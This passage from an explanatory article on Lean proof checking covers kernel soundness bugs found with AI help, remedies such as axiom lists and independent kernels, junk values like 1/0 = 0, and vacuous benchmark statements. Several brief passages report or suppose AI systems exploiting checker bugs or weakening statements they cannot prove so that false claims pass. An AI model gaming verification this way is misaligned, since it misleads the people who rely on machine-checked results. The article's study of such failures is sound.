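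The "disproof" had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda had a different bug, a missing check on another kind of expression, and Kumar's file took advantage of both bugs. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week earlier, but the version that accepted the file predated the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but, according to de Moura, cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

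People found more kernel bugs that summer, nearly all with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another one a few days before the Collatz file appeared. The table counts only faults that could get a false statement accepted.

| Release (2026) | Faults | Found by | Did separate checking catch them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July 22 | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, even with the same kernel in a separate process |
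| 4.32.2, July 28 | 1 (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only with an up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0, August 10 | 3 more, and 1 possible | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI system for cybersecurity | Yes, nanoda caught them all |
| 4.34.0, September 14 | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda missed one |

In every case, somebody had to construct the input deliberately, usually with a metaprogram that sends a malformed definition straight to the kernel. A script that used only `simp`, `ring` and `linarith` would not have triggered any of these faults. But an AI system can also write metaprograms, so the Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

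So far the danger seems to be mostly theoretical. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* that he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, apart from publicity stunts that made it look that way (Breitner 2026). The DeepSeek case may be a partial exception, since nobody had asked that model to look for bugs. But it involved a lost error message, not the kernel, and the model may have found it by accident.

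### Axiom lists, clean rechecks and other kernels

The easiest remedy is to run `#print axioms` on the final theorem. This would have exposed even the `apply?` fault, though indirectly. Rute explains that the command would have given an error saying the theorem did not exist. The same check is one of four in *ProofGate*, an audit of published prover results.

The list of axioms can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a small website's audit of its own Lean files, gives a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two of the standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three. The theorem means the same in both versions; only a library proof it relies on had changed.

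A more thorough check is to run the kernel again in a clean process. Building a Lean project runs all the code in it, and some of that code could tamper with Lean's records and store a theorem that the kernel never checked. After the build, lean4checker reads the stored proofs and runs each one through the kernel again. It would not have caught the `apply?` fault by itself, because there was no stored theorem to recheck.

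A clean recheck with the same kernel repeats most of that kernel's mistakes, so the last remedy is to use other kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative kernel for Lean 4. It could check all of Mathlib and took 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel. However, an alternative helps only where it differs from the original, and Lean4Lean had copied the official kernel's treatment of data types, including the Collatz bug.

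| Problem | Axiom list | Clean recheck | Other kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply?` fault | Exposes it (no such theorem) | Misses it | Miss it, unless they know which theorem to expect |
| `native_decide` | Shows the extra axiom | Cannot verify the calculation | Cannot verify the calculation |
| Theorem stored without a kernel check | Misses it | Catches it | Catch it |
| Kernel bug | Misses it | Catches it only if the bug needs hostile code in the same process | Catch it, unless they have a matching bug |

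Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that a second kernel is worth the cost. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote at the end of July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He prefers an older design in which only the kernel's own functions can create a theorem, so that the system doesn't have to store large proof terms at all. (Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as he says himself.)

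Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the first batch of faults Selsam found. Those were test cases from people hunting for bugs, so Paulson could reply that no second kernel has yet saved anyone from a false theorem in ordinary work. But hardly any false proofs are known to have got past the first kernel there, so a second kernel has had little to catch.

Lean's developers have since proved a kernel correct. De Moura (2026) introduced this kernel, con-leche, in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in ordinary set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz "disproof". The official kernel checked the proof, which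 is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to trigger it.

The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` has rechecked a project with the official kernel and four others (con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean). When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people turned to con-leche to check it.

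Size is now a bigger obstacle than speed. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, but de Moura says that the current method for external kernels does not scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Compiling such a project can also be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he writes on Xena that he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

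None of these remedies tests whether the formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express. In Artificial Wasteland's audit, six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, yet 13 statements on its pages were stronger than what the files proved.

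## What happens when a proof reaches a division by zero or another undefined operation?

A Lean proof can continue past a division by zero because any number divided by 0 is defined to be 0. For example, `by simp` is a complete proof of `(1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0`. Mathlib gives similar default values to most operations that are ordinarily undefined for some inputs. Lean users call these junk values, but the kernel treats them like any other values. They cause no contradiction and make many proofs shorter, but they can also change the meaning of a formal statement that looks exactly like a textbook formula.

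### Why there has to be a value

Every function in Lean has a type that specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. Division of real numbers has the type `ℝ → ℝ → ℝ`, so it takes any two real numbers and returns a real number. It cannot stop with an error, so `1 / 0` must be a real number. Subtraction of natural numbers must likewise return a natural number, so 0 − 1 can't be −1, as a reply to a beginner in the Zulip Chat Archive explains. Lean returns 0 instead.

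In the Lean chat forum thread *Norm num and junk values*, Darylgolden (2026) asked whether `norm_num` could warn people when it uses a default value, which it can't do at present. Another user, Thomas Murrills, replied with a list of ways to handle division. One is to require a proof that y isn't 0 before anyone may write x / y. Lean already does something similar for lists. If you ask for item 5 of a three-item list, you get an error saying that a proof that the position exists is required. James Hanson, a critic of default values, contrasted this with division in the same thread and called the silent handling of 1/0 "a fundamental UX failure".

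Division could also return an "option", which is either a number or a marker for "no result". Mathlib's *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers* offers a subtraction that works this way. The drawback is that every later calculation has to handle both cases. When somebody asked about this in October 2025, Kenny Lau posted a division that returns an option, then asked people not to do it in Mathlib (Zulip Chat Archive).

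A more radical alternative is to change the logic so that a statement can be undefined as well as true or false. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that even x = x would then hold only where x is defined, and that mathematicians would have to give up classical logic. In a mailing-list exchange with Kerber, he recalled choosing the simpler solution of defining n/0 as 0 when he developed arithmetic for the first logic that Isabelle supported. Quite a few proof assistants now use the same rule.

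### The default values that matter most in physics

| Operation | Value in Lean | Lemma | Does `simp` use it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x / 0 | 0 | `div_zero` | Yes |
| √x for negative x | 0 | `Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos` | No |
| a − b for natural numbers with a < b | 0 | `tsub_eq_zero_of_le` | For explicit numbers, yes, by calculation; for variables it needs a proof that a ≤ b |
| Derivative of a function where it has none | 0 | `deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt` | No |
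| Integral of a function that isn't integrable | 0 | `MeasureTheory.integral_undef` | No |

The difference in the last column comes from the `@[simp]` tag. `div_zero` has it in Mathlib's *Groups with an adjoined zero element*, so `simp` replaces x/0 with 0 wherever it occurs. In Mathlib's *Square root of a real number*, the lemma that √0 = 0 has the tag, but the lemma that √x = 0 for negative x doesn't. The lemmas on derivatives and integrals don't have it either, and an author who uses them must first prove that the derivative or integral doesn't exist. Subtraction of explicit numbers doesn't need a lemma. Lean's *Natural numbers*, a page of older documentation, proves 5 − 10 = 0 with `rfl`.

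Default values aren't always 0. *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023) started a forum discussion about how to choose them, in which Joseph Myers pointed out that several real functions take the real part of the corresponding complex function as their default. The complex square root of −4 is 2i, whose real part is 0, so in Lean √(−4) = 0. The complex logarithm of −2 has real part log 2, so log(−2) = log 2.

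Lean also rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0. If an author writes `x ^ (1/2)` for the square root of a real number x, Lean treats the exponent as a natural number unless the author specifies another type, so the result is x⁰ = 1. The formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π(L/g)^(1/2), would then give 2π seconds for every length.

Lean gives a derivative the value 0 where it doesn't exist, and this default can make a standard result false. The theorem about constant acceleration, `distance_from_rest`, had hypotheses of the form `HasDerivAt x (v t) t`, which means that the derivative of x exists at time t and equals v(t). An author might prefer `deriv x t = v t`, which looks more like the textbook, but with `deriv` in both hypotheses the theorem is false. Suppose the cart jumps forward by one metre just as it starts to move, and otherwise follows the usual parabola. Its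 position has no derivative at the moment of the jump, so Lean uses 0, which is the correct speed for a cart starting from rest. This motion therefore satisfies the hypotheses, but the cart ends up a metre ahead of the position the formula gives.

A familiar integral can have a different value in Lean. Physicists often say that the integral of sin(x)/x over the whole line is π, meaning the limit of integrals over longer and longer intervals. Mathlib's *Bochner integral* is defined only for functions whose absolute value has a finite integral, and Mathlib assigns 0 to the rest. The absolute value of sin(x)/x has an infinite integral, so Lean's value is 0 and the textbook equation is false. An author who translated the equation symbol by symbol would at least be warned by the failed proof. Somebody trying to prove that the electric field of a point charge contains a finite amount of energy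 would get no such warning. In classical physics that energy is infinite, because it comes from integrating 1/r² down to r = 0, but the Bochner integral gives 0, which is finite, so the false claim can be proved.

### A particle at the speed of light

The following example is invented, but the physics is standard. In special relativity, a particle of mass m moving at speed v has energy γmc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A particle at rest has γ = 1 and energy mc². As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so no particle with mass can reach the speed of light. The formula therefore comes with the condition v < c, which textbooks often don't bother to repeat. Suppose that an author copies the formula and leaves the condition out:

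```lean
noncomputable def gamma (c v : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  1 / √(1 - v ^ 2 / c ^ 2)

noncomputable def energy (m c v : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  gamma c v * m * c ^ 2
```

(`noncomputable` only stops Lean from compiling the definition into a program.) Lean accepts the code, which agrees with the textbook for speeds below c.

| Speed | 1 − v²/c² | γ in physics | `gamma` in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8c | 0.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
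| 0.99c | 0.0199 | 7.09 | 7.09 |
| c | 0 | No value | 0 |
| 2c | −3 | No real value | 0 |

At v = c, the square root is legitimately 0, and the division by zero gives 0. Above c the square root is already a default value. So `gamma` climbs towards infinity as the particle speeds up, then drops to 0 at the speed of light and stays there. This makes an absurd theorem provable:

```lean
theorem exists_zero_energy (m c : ℝ) (hm : 0 < m) (hc : 0 < c) :
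    ∃ v, energy m c v = 0 := by
  use c
  simp [energy, gamma, hc.ne']
```

The formal statement appears to mean that a particle with mass has zero energy at some speed, but in physics its energy is never less than mc². The proof sets v = c, and `simp` then simplifies c²/c² to 1, 1 − 1 to 0, √0 to 0, and 1/0 to 0. The kernel is right to accept the proof because the function `energy` does equal 0 at v = c, although that value isn't the energy of any physical object.

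Now suppose that the same author tries to prove the true claim, again without the condition on v:

```lean
theorem rest_energy_le (m c v : ℝ) (hm : 0 < m) (hc : 0 < c) :
    m * c ^ 2 ≤ energy m c v
```

This statement is false, because at v = c it reads mc² ≤ 0. No tactic can prove it, and the failure is informative. To show that γ is at least 1, the author needs the square root to be positive. The Mathlib lemma `Real.sqrt_pos` reduces that to 0 < 1 − v²/c², which holds exactly when |v| < c. The proof gets stuck on the very hypothesis that is missing. (It has to be |v| < c because v in the code is any real number, including a negative one.)

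A default value can hide a missing hypothesis or expose it, depending on the claim. Claims that something exists are especially likely to hide one, because a single bad input can serve as the example. A claim about all inputs must also hold for the bad ones, where it often fails. For example, the relation E² = (pc)² + (mc²)² between energy and momentum fails at v = c, because Lean sets γ to 0 there, making the energy γmc² and the momentum γmv both 0 while mc² is not.

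But this is only a tendency. The equation p = Ev/c² holds at every v, because both sides are 0 when v exceeds c. The missing hypothesis does little harm here, unless someone cites the theorem as a result about faster-than-light particles.

### Goldbach's conjecture with the wrong minus sign

A claim about all inputs can also become trivially true. The even Goldbach conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a Lean statement that could pass for a version of it. The intended claim is that every even n from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes, p + q = n. Karazoupis replaced the equation with (p + q) − n = 0. In simplified form, with a proof, the result looks like this:

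```lean
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h6 : 6 ≤ n) (hn : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The two equations would be equivalent with ordinary subtraction, but subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. Mathlib's *Lemmas about subtraction in unbundled canonically ordered monoids* includes the rule `tsub_eq_zero_iff_le`, by which a − b = 0 exactly when a ≤ b. The theorem therefore requires only two odd primes whose sum is at most n, and 3 and 3 always satisfy this. For n = 20, the last condition is (3 + 3) − 20 = 0, which is true in Lean. The proof doesn't use the hypothesis that n is even.

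Karazoupis submitted the statement and proof to Comparator Live, a checking service, under Lean 4.36.0, and both passed all six kernel checks. The file added no axioms, contained no `sorry`, and used the standard definitions of prime numbers and arithmetic. A separate calculation with exact integers then tested the pair (3, 3) on 999,998 targets, the number of even numbers from 6 to two million. The pair added up to the target only for 6 and failed in the other 999,997 cases.

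That count follows from the construction, since 3 + 3 can equal only one number. The more important result is that all six checks passed, and each had worked correctly. Karazoupis planted this error, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors happen by accident. They do happen, however. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several problems in two benchmarks, FormalMATH and ProverBench, where natural-number subtraction had changed the meaning.

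Authors might use natural numbers for many quantities in physics, such as counts of atoms or photons. Someone could express the conservation of carbon atoms in a chemical reaction as `before - after = 0`. A reaction that starts with two carbon atoms and ends with five would satisfy this equation. One fix is to write `before = after`. Another is to convert the numbers to integers first, as in `(before : ℤ) - after = 0`, because then 2 − 5 is −3 rather than 0.

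### The case for default values

In Lean, 1/0 = 0. Lean's division agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined, and has an extra value where it isn't. To many mathematicians this looks like the start of a fallacy, because multiplying both sides by 0 seems to give 1 = 0. That would follow if (1/0) · 0 were 1, but Mathlib's lemma for cancelling a divisor in this way, `inv_mul_cancel_right₀`, requires a proof that the divisor isn't 0. The left side is actually 0 · 0, so the equation becomes 0 = 0. Thomas Browning summarized this in the thread about `norm_num`: "Junk values allow you to prove junk theorems, but not false theorems". Wayne, in *divide by zero*, agrees that the definition is consistent, but adds that a good choice for a theorem prover isn't necessarily a good one for a programming language.

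The convention also saves work. Kevin Buzzard's standard example is (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which in Lean is true for every c, because both sides are 0 when c = 0. Without the default value, anyone using this rule would first have to prove that c isn't 0. The rule that 1/x has derivative −1/x² also holds at x = 0, where both sides are 0. Sébastien Gouëzel gives a more advanced example, the formula for changing variables in an integral. Its users don't have to check that the function is integrable, because if it isn't, both sides are 0.

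A library lemma has a hypothesis where the default values would otherwise make the rule false. The integral of −f is minus the integral of f for any function, so `integral_neg` has no conditions. But `integral_add`, which splits the integral of f + g into two, requires both functions to be integrable. Suppose f is 1 everywhere except for an added bump with area 1, and g is −1 everywhere. Then f + g is just the bump, with integral 1, while f and g each have the default integral 0. Without its hypotheses, the lemma would give 1 = 0 + 0. Similarly, (√x)² = x requires 0 ≤ x. A second version has no condition, but its right-hand side is the larger of x and 0.

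Voss suggested a compromise in which 1 − 2 would still have a value, but the value would be hidden. That would block both the Goldbach proof and the particle without energy, since neither 6 − 20 = 0 nor 1/0 = 0 would be provable. But the shortcuts depend on knowing the values. If the value of x/0 were hidden, nobody could prove that (a + b)/0 = a/0 + b/0. Gabriel Ebner added that people could still prove odd facts about a hidden value, such as that its square plus 1 is positive. Voss came to agree that 1 − 2 = 0 is probably the best choice in practice.

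Reid Barton disagreed with the whole approach. He argued that authors almost always need to know that what they wrote is well defined, so they might as well supply the proof as an input to the function, where later automation can use it. Patrick Johnson objected that rewriting terms that contain proofs constantly produces errors. For long proofs, the majority probably has the better argument, and Barton himself didn't expect Mathlib to change. But his design has a clear advantage for new definitions such as `gamma`, which would not compile until the author supplied a proof that |v| < c.

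### Why the defence doesn't extend to new statements

Darylgolden had asked about warnings because of a tool, built outside Lean, that used `norm_num` in simplifying trigonometric expressions. The tool had turned an expression that shouldn't be zero into 0 through a division by zero. Several people replied that the error must have come from an earlier invalid step, not from the rule n/0 = 0. The tool had replaced a sensible expression with one that divides by zero, and they said Lean would not have proved the two equal. Buzzard stated the principle as "If the question is not junk then the answer will not be junk".

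This is a good defence for proofs. If a formal statement is faithful, default values within its proof don't matter, because the conclusion is still true and still means what its author intended. But a newly written statement may not be faithful. The claim in `exists_zero_energy` included a division by zero because it allowed v to be c, even though nothing went wrong in the proof.

The hypotheses on library lemmas don't help here either, because they apply only when somebody uses the lemma. Lean requires a proof that x isn't negative before anyone can replace (√x)² with x, but not when someone writes √x in a definition. Mathlib's contributors had to work out which rules hold at 0 and which need a condition, and nobody has yet done this for a definition that an AI system has just written.

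Default values may change. In an April 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard recalled that Mathlib's value for the square root of −1 had changed at least once, and he wondered whether it might change again. A statement that includes inputs for which an operation is undefined could be true in one version of the library and false in the next, while excluding those inputs protects its meaning from such a change.

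Authors can avoid most of these problems by writing statements that don't depend on default values. `HasDerivAt` states that a derivative exists, `Integrable` does the same for an integral, and integers allow negative differences. Buzzard advised Darylgolden not to divide by 0, subtract natural numbers, or divide natural numbers or integers. Darylgolden replied that checking for this by hand wasn't practical, because the program called `norm_num` many times as it ran. People who let an AI system write their definitions face much the same difficulty.

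## How can hypotheses and quantifiers make a theorem trivial?

The theorem about a massive particle with zero energy was provable only because Lean gives 1/0 a value. A statement can also be trivial to prove when every operation in it has its ordinary meaning, because its hypotheses contradict each other or already contain the conclusion, or because "for every" and "there is" are in the wrong order. In each case Lean accepts the proof, the axiom list shows no problem, and the script can be a single line. The finished files look similar, but the faults need different repairs.

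| Fault | What the code amounts to | Why it is easy to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory hypotheses | If A is true and A is false, then C | No case satisfies the hypotheses |
| Assumed conclusion | If C, then C | The proof repeats a hypothesis |
| Wrong quantifier order | For every m there is a K that works for that m | The proof can choose a new K each time |

### Hypotheses that cannot all hold

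A theorem of the form "if A, then C" fails only if there is a case where A is true and C is false. If A is never true, there is no such case, so the theorem holds whatever C is. A theorem whose hypotheses can never all hold is called vacuous. One can also derive C from the contradiction that A is both true and false. Since A is true, "A or C" is true, and since A is false, C must be true.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a minimal example, shown here with a proof:

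```lean
theorem broken (P : ℤ → Prop) (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : P x := by
  linarith
```

`P` can be any property of whole numbers. Since the goal isn't an inequality, `linarith` ignores it and finds a contradiction by adding `h₁` and `h₂`. As with `simp_all` and the hypothesis n + 1 = 0, no message warns the user that the proof didn't use the goal.

Contradictions are harder to spot in longer statements. The benchmark CombiBench contains 100 combinatorics problems, including one about an infinite word in the letters a and b. A word has period N if shifting it by N places changes nothing, and the period is minimal if no smaller shift has the same effect. An early Lean version had these hypotheses:

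```lean
theorem imosl_2011_c6 (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ)
    (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
    (hW : Function.Periodic W N)
    (hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N') :
    EnoughWords W n := by
  exfalso
  exact hW' 0 (by omega) (by simp [Function.Periodic])
```

(`EnoughWords` stands in for the real conclusion, that W contains at least n words of a certain kind.) `hW'` was meant to make N the minimal period. But N′ can be any natural number below N, including 0. Shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so every word has period 0 and no word satisfies `hW'`.

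The proof needs only two lines. The first, `exfalso`, replaces the goal with `False`. The second applies `hW'` to 0 and uses `simp` to prove that W has period 0, which contradicts `hW'`. The proof doesn't use the letters in the word. Changing the hypothesis to `∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N'` fixes the problem, and CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

The CombiBench theorem became trivial to prove because a missing `0 <` made a hypothesis too strong. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem also lacked a `0 <`, but that omission made the conclusion too strong, so the statement was impossible to prove.

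Mistranslated notation can also make hypotheses contradictory. One competition problem takes numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and defines aₙ₊₁ to be a₁, so that a formula can wrap around from the last number to the first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a translation in which all n + 1 numbers increase strictly and the last equals the first. For n ≥ 1, no such numbers exist. The translator should have required only the first n to increase.

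Finding the contradiction can also take serious mathematics. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a case from their formalization of a reference work on special functions. The work gives an approximate formula for the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. It numbers the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed instead that their real parts increase, and that the list contains every zero in that quarter.

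These assumptions conflict. Zeros far from the origin lie closer and closer to the real axis, and swapping the real and imaginary parts of each one gives another zero. The real parts of these swapped zeros get arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first in the list. The proof compiled, and every AI judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the statement as a correct translation.

Replacing "real part" with "absolute value" would not fully repair the theorem, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value and a strictly increasing list can't contain both. The hypotheses also have to exclude the mirror images, for example by requiring the real part to be larger than the imaginary part. The theorem is vacuous, but proving it isn't easy, because a proof has to establish where the zeros lie before it can reach the contradiction.

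Some theorems are vacuous only in certain cases. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a task about a circuit that combines several quantum operations into a weighted sum, using extra qubits to label them. Two extra qubits provide four labels, and three provide eight. The hypotheses can all hold only if every label is used, so the theorem covers a sum of four operations but is vacuous for a sum of three. The paper points this out, and its written version of the problem has the same restriction.

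### A conclusion among the hypotheses

The quickest way to assume a conclusion is to make it a definition. Yin and colleagues show how someone could "prove" the law for distance under constant acceleration:

```lean
noncomputable def distanceTraveled (a t : ℝ) : ℝ := a * t ^ 2 / 2

theorem distanceTraveled_eq (a t : ℝ) :
    distanceTraveled a t = a * t ^ 2 / 2 := rfl
```

The code contains no trajectory and no velocity. The definition sets the distance to ½at², and the theorem confirms that it is ½at².

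The assumption is less obvious when it is a hypothesis with a respectable name. FormalPhysics, the dataset that Meadows and colleagues built with AI help, includes a problem about Gauss's law for gravity. The problem starts from Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4πGρ, which relates the gravitational potential φ to the density of matter ρ at every point. On paper, one integrates both sides over a region. The right side becomes 4πG times the mass inside. The divergence theorem turns the left side into the flux of ∇φ through the region's surface, so the flux equals 4πG times the mass, which is Gauss's law. The Lean version is this:

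```lean
theorem C5_gauss_from_poisson (G : ℝ) (S V1 V2 : ℝ)
    (hPoisson : V1 = (4 * π * G) * V2)
    (hDivThm : S = V1) :
    S = (4 * π * G) * V2 := by
  simpa [hPoisson] using hDivThm
```

`S` is supposed to be the flux, `V1` the integral of ∇²φ, and `V2` the mass, but in the code they are just three arbitrary real numbers. `simpa` uses `hPoisson` to replace `V1` in `hDivThm`, which gives the goal.

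Assuming the divergence theorem is worse than assuming Poisson's equation. Poisson's equation is a physical law supplied by the problem, but the divergence theorem is the only mathematical step needed to get from it to Gauss's law, so assuming the theorem leaves nothing to prove. Meadows and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to Mathlib's lack of native support for vector calculus.

A one-dimensional version shows what a repair looks like. If the matter lies in infinite flat layers, φ changes only with height, and the fundamental theorem of calculus can take the place of the divergence theorem. With g for the derivative of φ, the statement becomes:

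```lean
theorem gauss_flat_layers (G a b : ℝ) (g ρ : ℝ → ℝ) (hρ : Continuous ρ)
    (hPoisson : ∀ x, HasDerivAt g (4 * π * G * ρ x) x) :
    g b - g a = 4 * π * G * ∫ x in a..b, ρ x
```

`hPoisson` now states Poisson's equation at every height, as a relation between two functions. `hρ` ensures that the integral exists, so Lean doesn't use a default value. The conclusion relates g at two heights to the mass between them, and that mass appears in no hypothesis. Proving it requires the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is in Mathlib.

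Yin and colleagues found an assumed conclusion in another task from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The task concerns phase estimation, a quantum algorithm that takes an eigenvector of an operation (a state that the operation changes only by a phase) and writes that phase into a separate register. The goal is to prove that, given a superposition αu₁ + βu₂ of two eigenvectors, the algorithm produces a superposition of their separate outputs with the same coefficients.

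The formal statement never builds the phase-estimation circuit. It takes the circuit's action on an eigenvector as a hypothesis. Without the quantum notation, roughly this remains:

```lean
theorem qpe_skeleton {V W : Type*} [AddCommGroup V] [Module ℂ V]
    [AddCommGroup W] [Module ℂ W] (F : V →ₗ[ℂ] W)
    (u₁ u₂ : V) (w₁ w₂ : W) (α β : ℂ)
    (h₁ : F u₁ = w₁) (h₂ : F u₂ = w₂) :
    F (α • u₁ + β • u₂) = α • w₁ + β • w₂ := by
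  simp [h₁, h₂]
```

`F` can be any linear map, and the conclusion is what "linear" means, written out for two vectors.

The task's hypothesis assumes the action on a single eigenvector without tying it to any circuit. In the task's defense, a student would probably solve the exercise the same way on paper, citing the textbook for that action, but the textbook's result has been proved for a particular circuit. To repair the task, an author would build the circuit from its gates, prove the action on one eigenvector as a lemma, and cite the lemma in place of the assumption.

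### "For every" before "there is"

The order of quantifiers, the phrases "for every" (`∀` in Lean) and "there is" (`∃`), can change a statement's meaning because a value introduced by `∃` may depend on everything introduced before it. For example, "Every lock has a key that opens it" is true of most buildings, but "There is a key that opens every lock" is true only if the building has a master key.

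Yin and colleagues found this fault in a task about Trotterization, a method for simulating a quantum system. If two interactions A and B act on the system at once, the computer applies them alternately, in m short steps. The task asks for a proof that the error f(m) is of order 1/m, which means that some fixed number K satisfies f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. With ten times as many steps, the bound is a tenth as large. In the formal statement, "for every m" came before "there is a K". The fault is easiest to see with everything else removed:

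```lean
theorem trotter_skeleton (f : ℕ → ℝ) :
    ∀ m : ℕ, 0 < m → ∃ K : ℝ, f m ≤ K / m := by
  intro m hm
  exact ⟨m * f m, by simp [hm.ne']⟩
```

The proof chooses K = m·f(m). Then K/m is f(m), and `simp` closes the goal f(m) ≤ f(m). This works for any f, including an error that grows with the number of steps:

| Steps m | K if f(m) = 5/m | K if f(m) = m² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 |
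| 100 | 5 | 1,000,000 |

Only the middle column has a single K for all m. The repaired conclusion is `∃ K : ℝ, ∀ m : ℕ, 0 < m → f m ≤ K / m`. This does not hold for every f, so the proof has to use facts about the actual simulation error. The standard bound has K = t²‖AB − BA‖/2, where t is the simulated time. K may depend on A, B and t, but not on m.

Before testing any models, Zhang and colleagues rated the Trotter task 9 out of 10 for difficulty and the phase-estimation task 7. They compiled every statement in the benchmark, but compared a statement with its source by hand only where a mistranslation seemed most likely.

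Moving `∃` to the front is not always right. In the definition of a limit, the distance δ has to depend on the tolerance ε, and putting δ first would make the condition much too strict. The stricter order is still safer, because a mistake then tends to make the statement false, so the proof fails. Mei and Douglas give an example from a dataset of graduate-level problems, in which a single constant C must give a certain bound for every complex number z with |z| ≤ 1. In one special case the bound is |z| ≤ C|z|², which requires C ≥ 1/|z| for every nonzero z. No constant is large enough, because 1/|z| grows without limit as z approaches 0.

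Here the original text was wrong, and the Lean version copied it faithfully. If the translator had let C depend on z, C = 1/|z| would have worked in this case, and the proof would have succeeded. An AI system allowed to edit a statement it can't prove could make a false claim provable in this way.

### When is a hypothesis a fair premise?

A theorem about nature needs physical hypotheses, so it is fine for `distance_from_rest` to assume constant acceleration. Yin and colleagues cite a proposal by Douglas, co-author of *Beyond LLM Judge*, that physics should enter a formal proof only through explicit hypotheses and a dictionary between physical quantities and mathematical objects.

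They illustrate it with the standard theory of superconductivity, which assumes that electrons effectively attract each other and that a simplified family of states describes them well enough. Physicists have good but not rigorous arguments for both assumptions. The rest can be rigorous, including the derivation of the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting.

A long list of hypotheses isn't suspicious in itself. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a two-line textbook statement about Shor's factoring algorithm becomes a theorem with six hypotheses. One follows from another and is included only because a Mathlib function needs it in that form. Meadows and colleagues found that about a quarter of the FormalPhysics examples include assumptions missing from the written text, such as that a denominator isn't zero. They consider this the only clearly beneficial difference between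 the formal versions and the originals.

To tell a fair premise from an assumed result, a reader can ask whether the hypothesis could be false even if all the mathematics is correct. Poisson's equation is a fair premise by this test, since it fails in very strong gravity. The divergence theorem always holds for a smooth field in an ordinary region, so it belongs in the proof rather than among the hypotheses. The reader can also check whether the formal proof still has to carry out the steps that lead from premises to conclusion in the original argument. A quick way to find out is to replace every suggestive name with a meaningless letter. The Gauss's law theorem then becomes "if a = b and b = kc, then a = kc", which follows by substitution alone.

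| Hypothesis | Could it be false in nature? | Work left for the proof | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration | Yes | Integrating the equation of motion | Fair premise |
| Electrons attract each other; simplified states suffice | Yes | Deriving the transition temperature | Fair premises |
| Poisson's equation at every height | Yes | Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus | Fair premise |
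| `hDivThm` | No | One substitution | Assumed result |
| Action of the phase-estimation circuit | No, once somebody specifies the circuit | Linearity | Assumed result |

(Contradictory hypotheses can pass both tests one by one, so they need a separate check.)

Whether a theorem can fairly assume a hypothesis or should prove it can depend on the definitions. One FormalPhysics theorem derives how a measurable quantity changes with time in quantum mechanics. It assumes an equation of the form dU/dt = cHU for the operator U that carries the system forward in time. If U is given without a definition, this equation is a form of Schrödinger's equation, a law of physics, and is a fair premise. But the original problem defines U as the exponential e^(iHt/ħ), so the equation follows from calculus and the proof ought to establish it.

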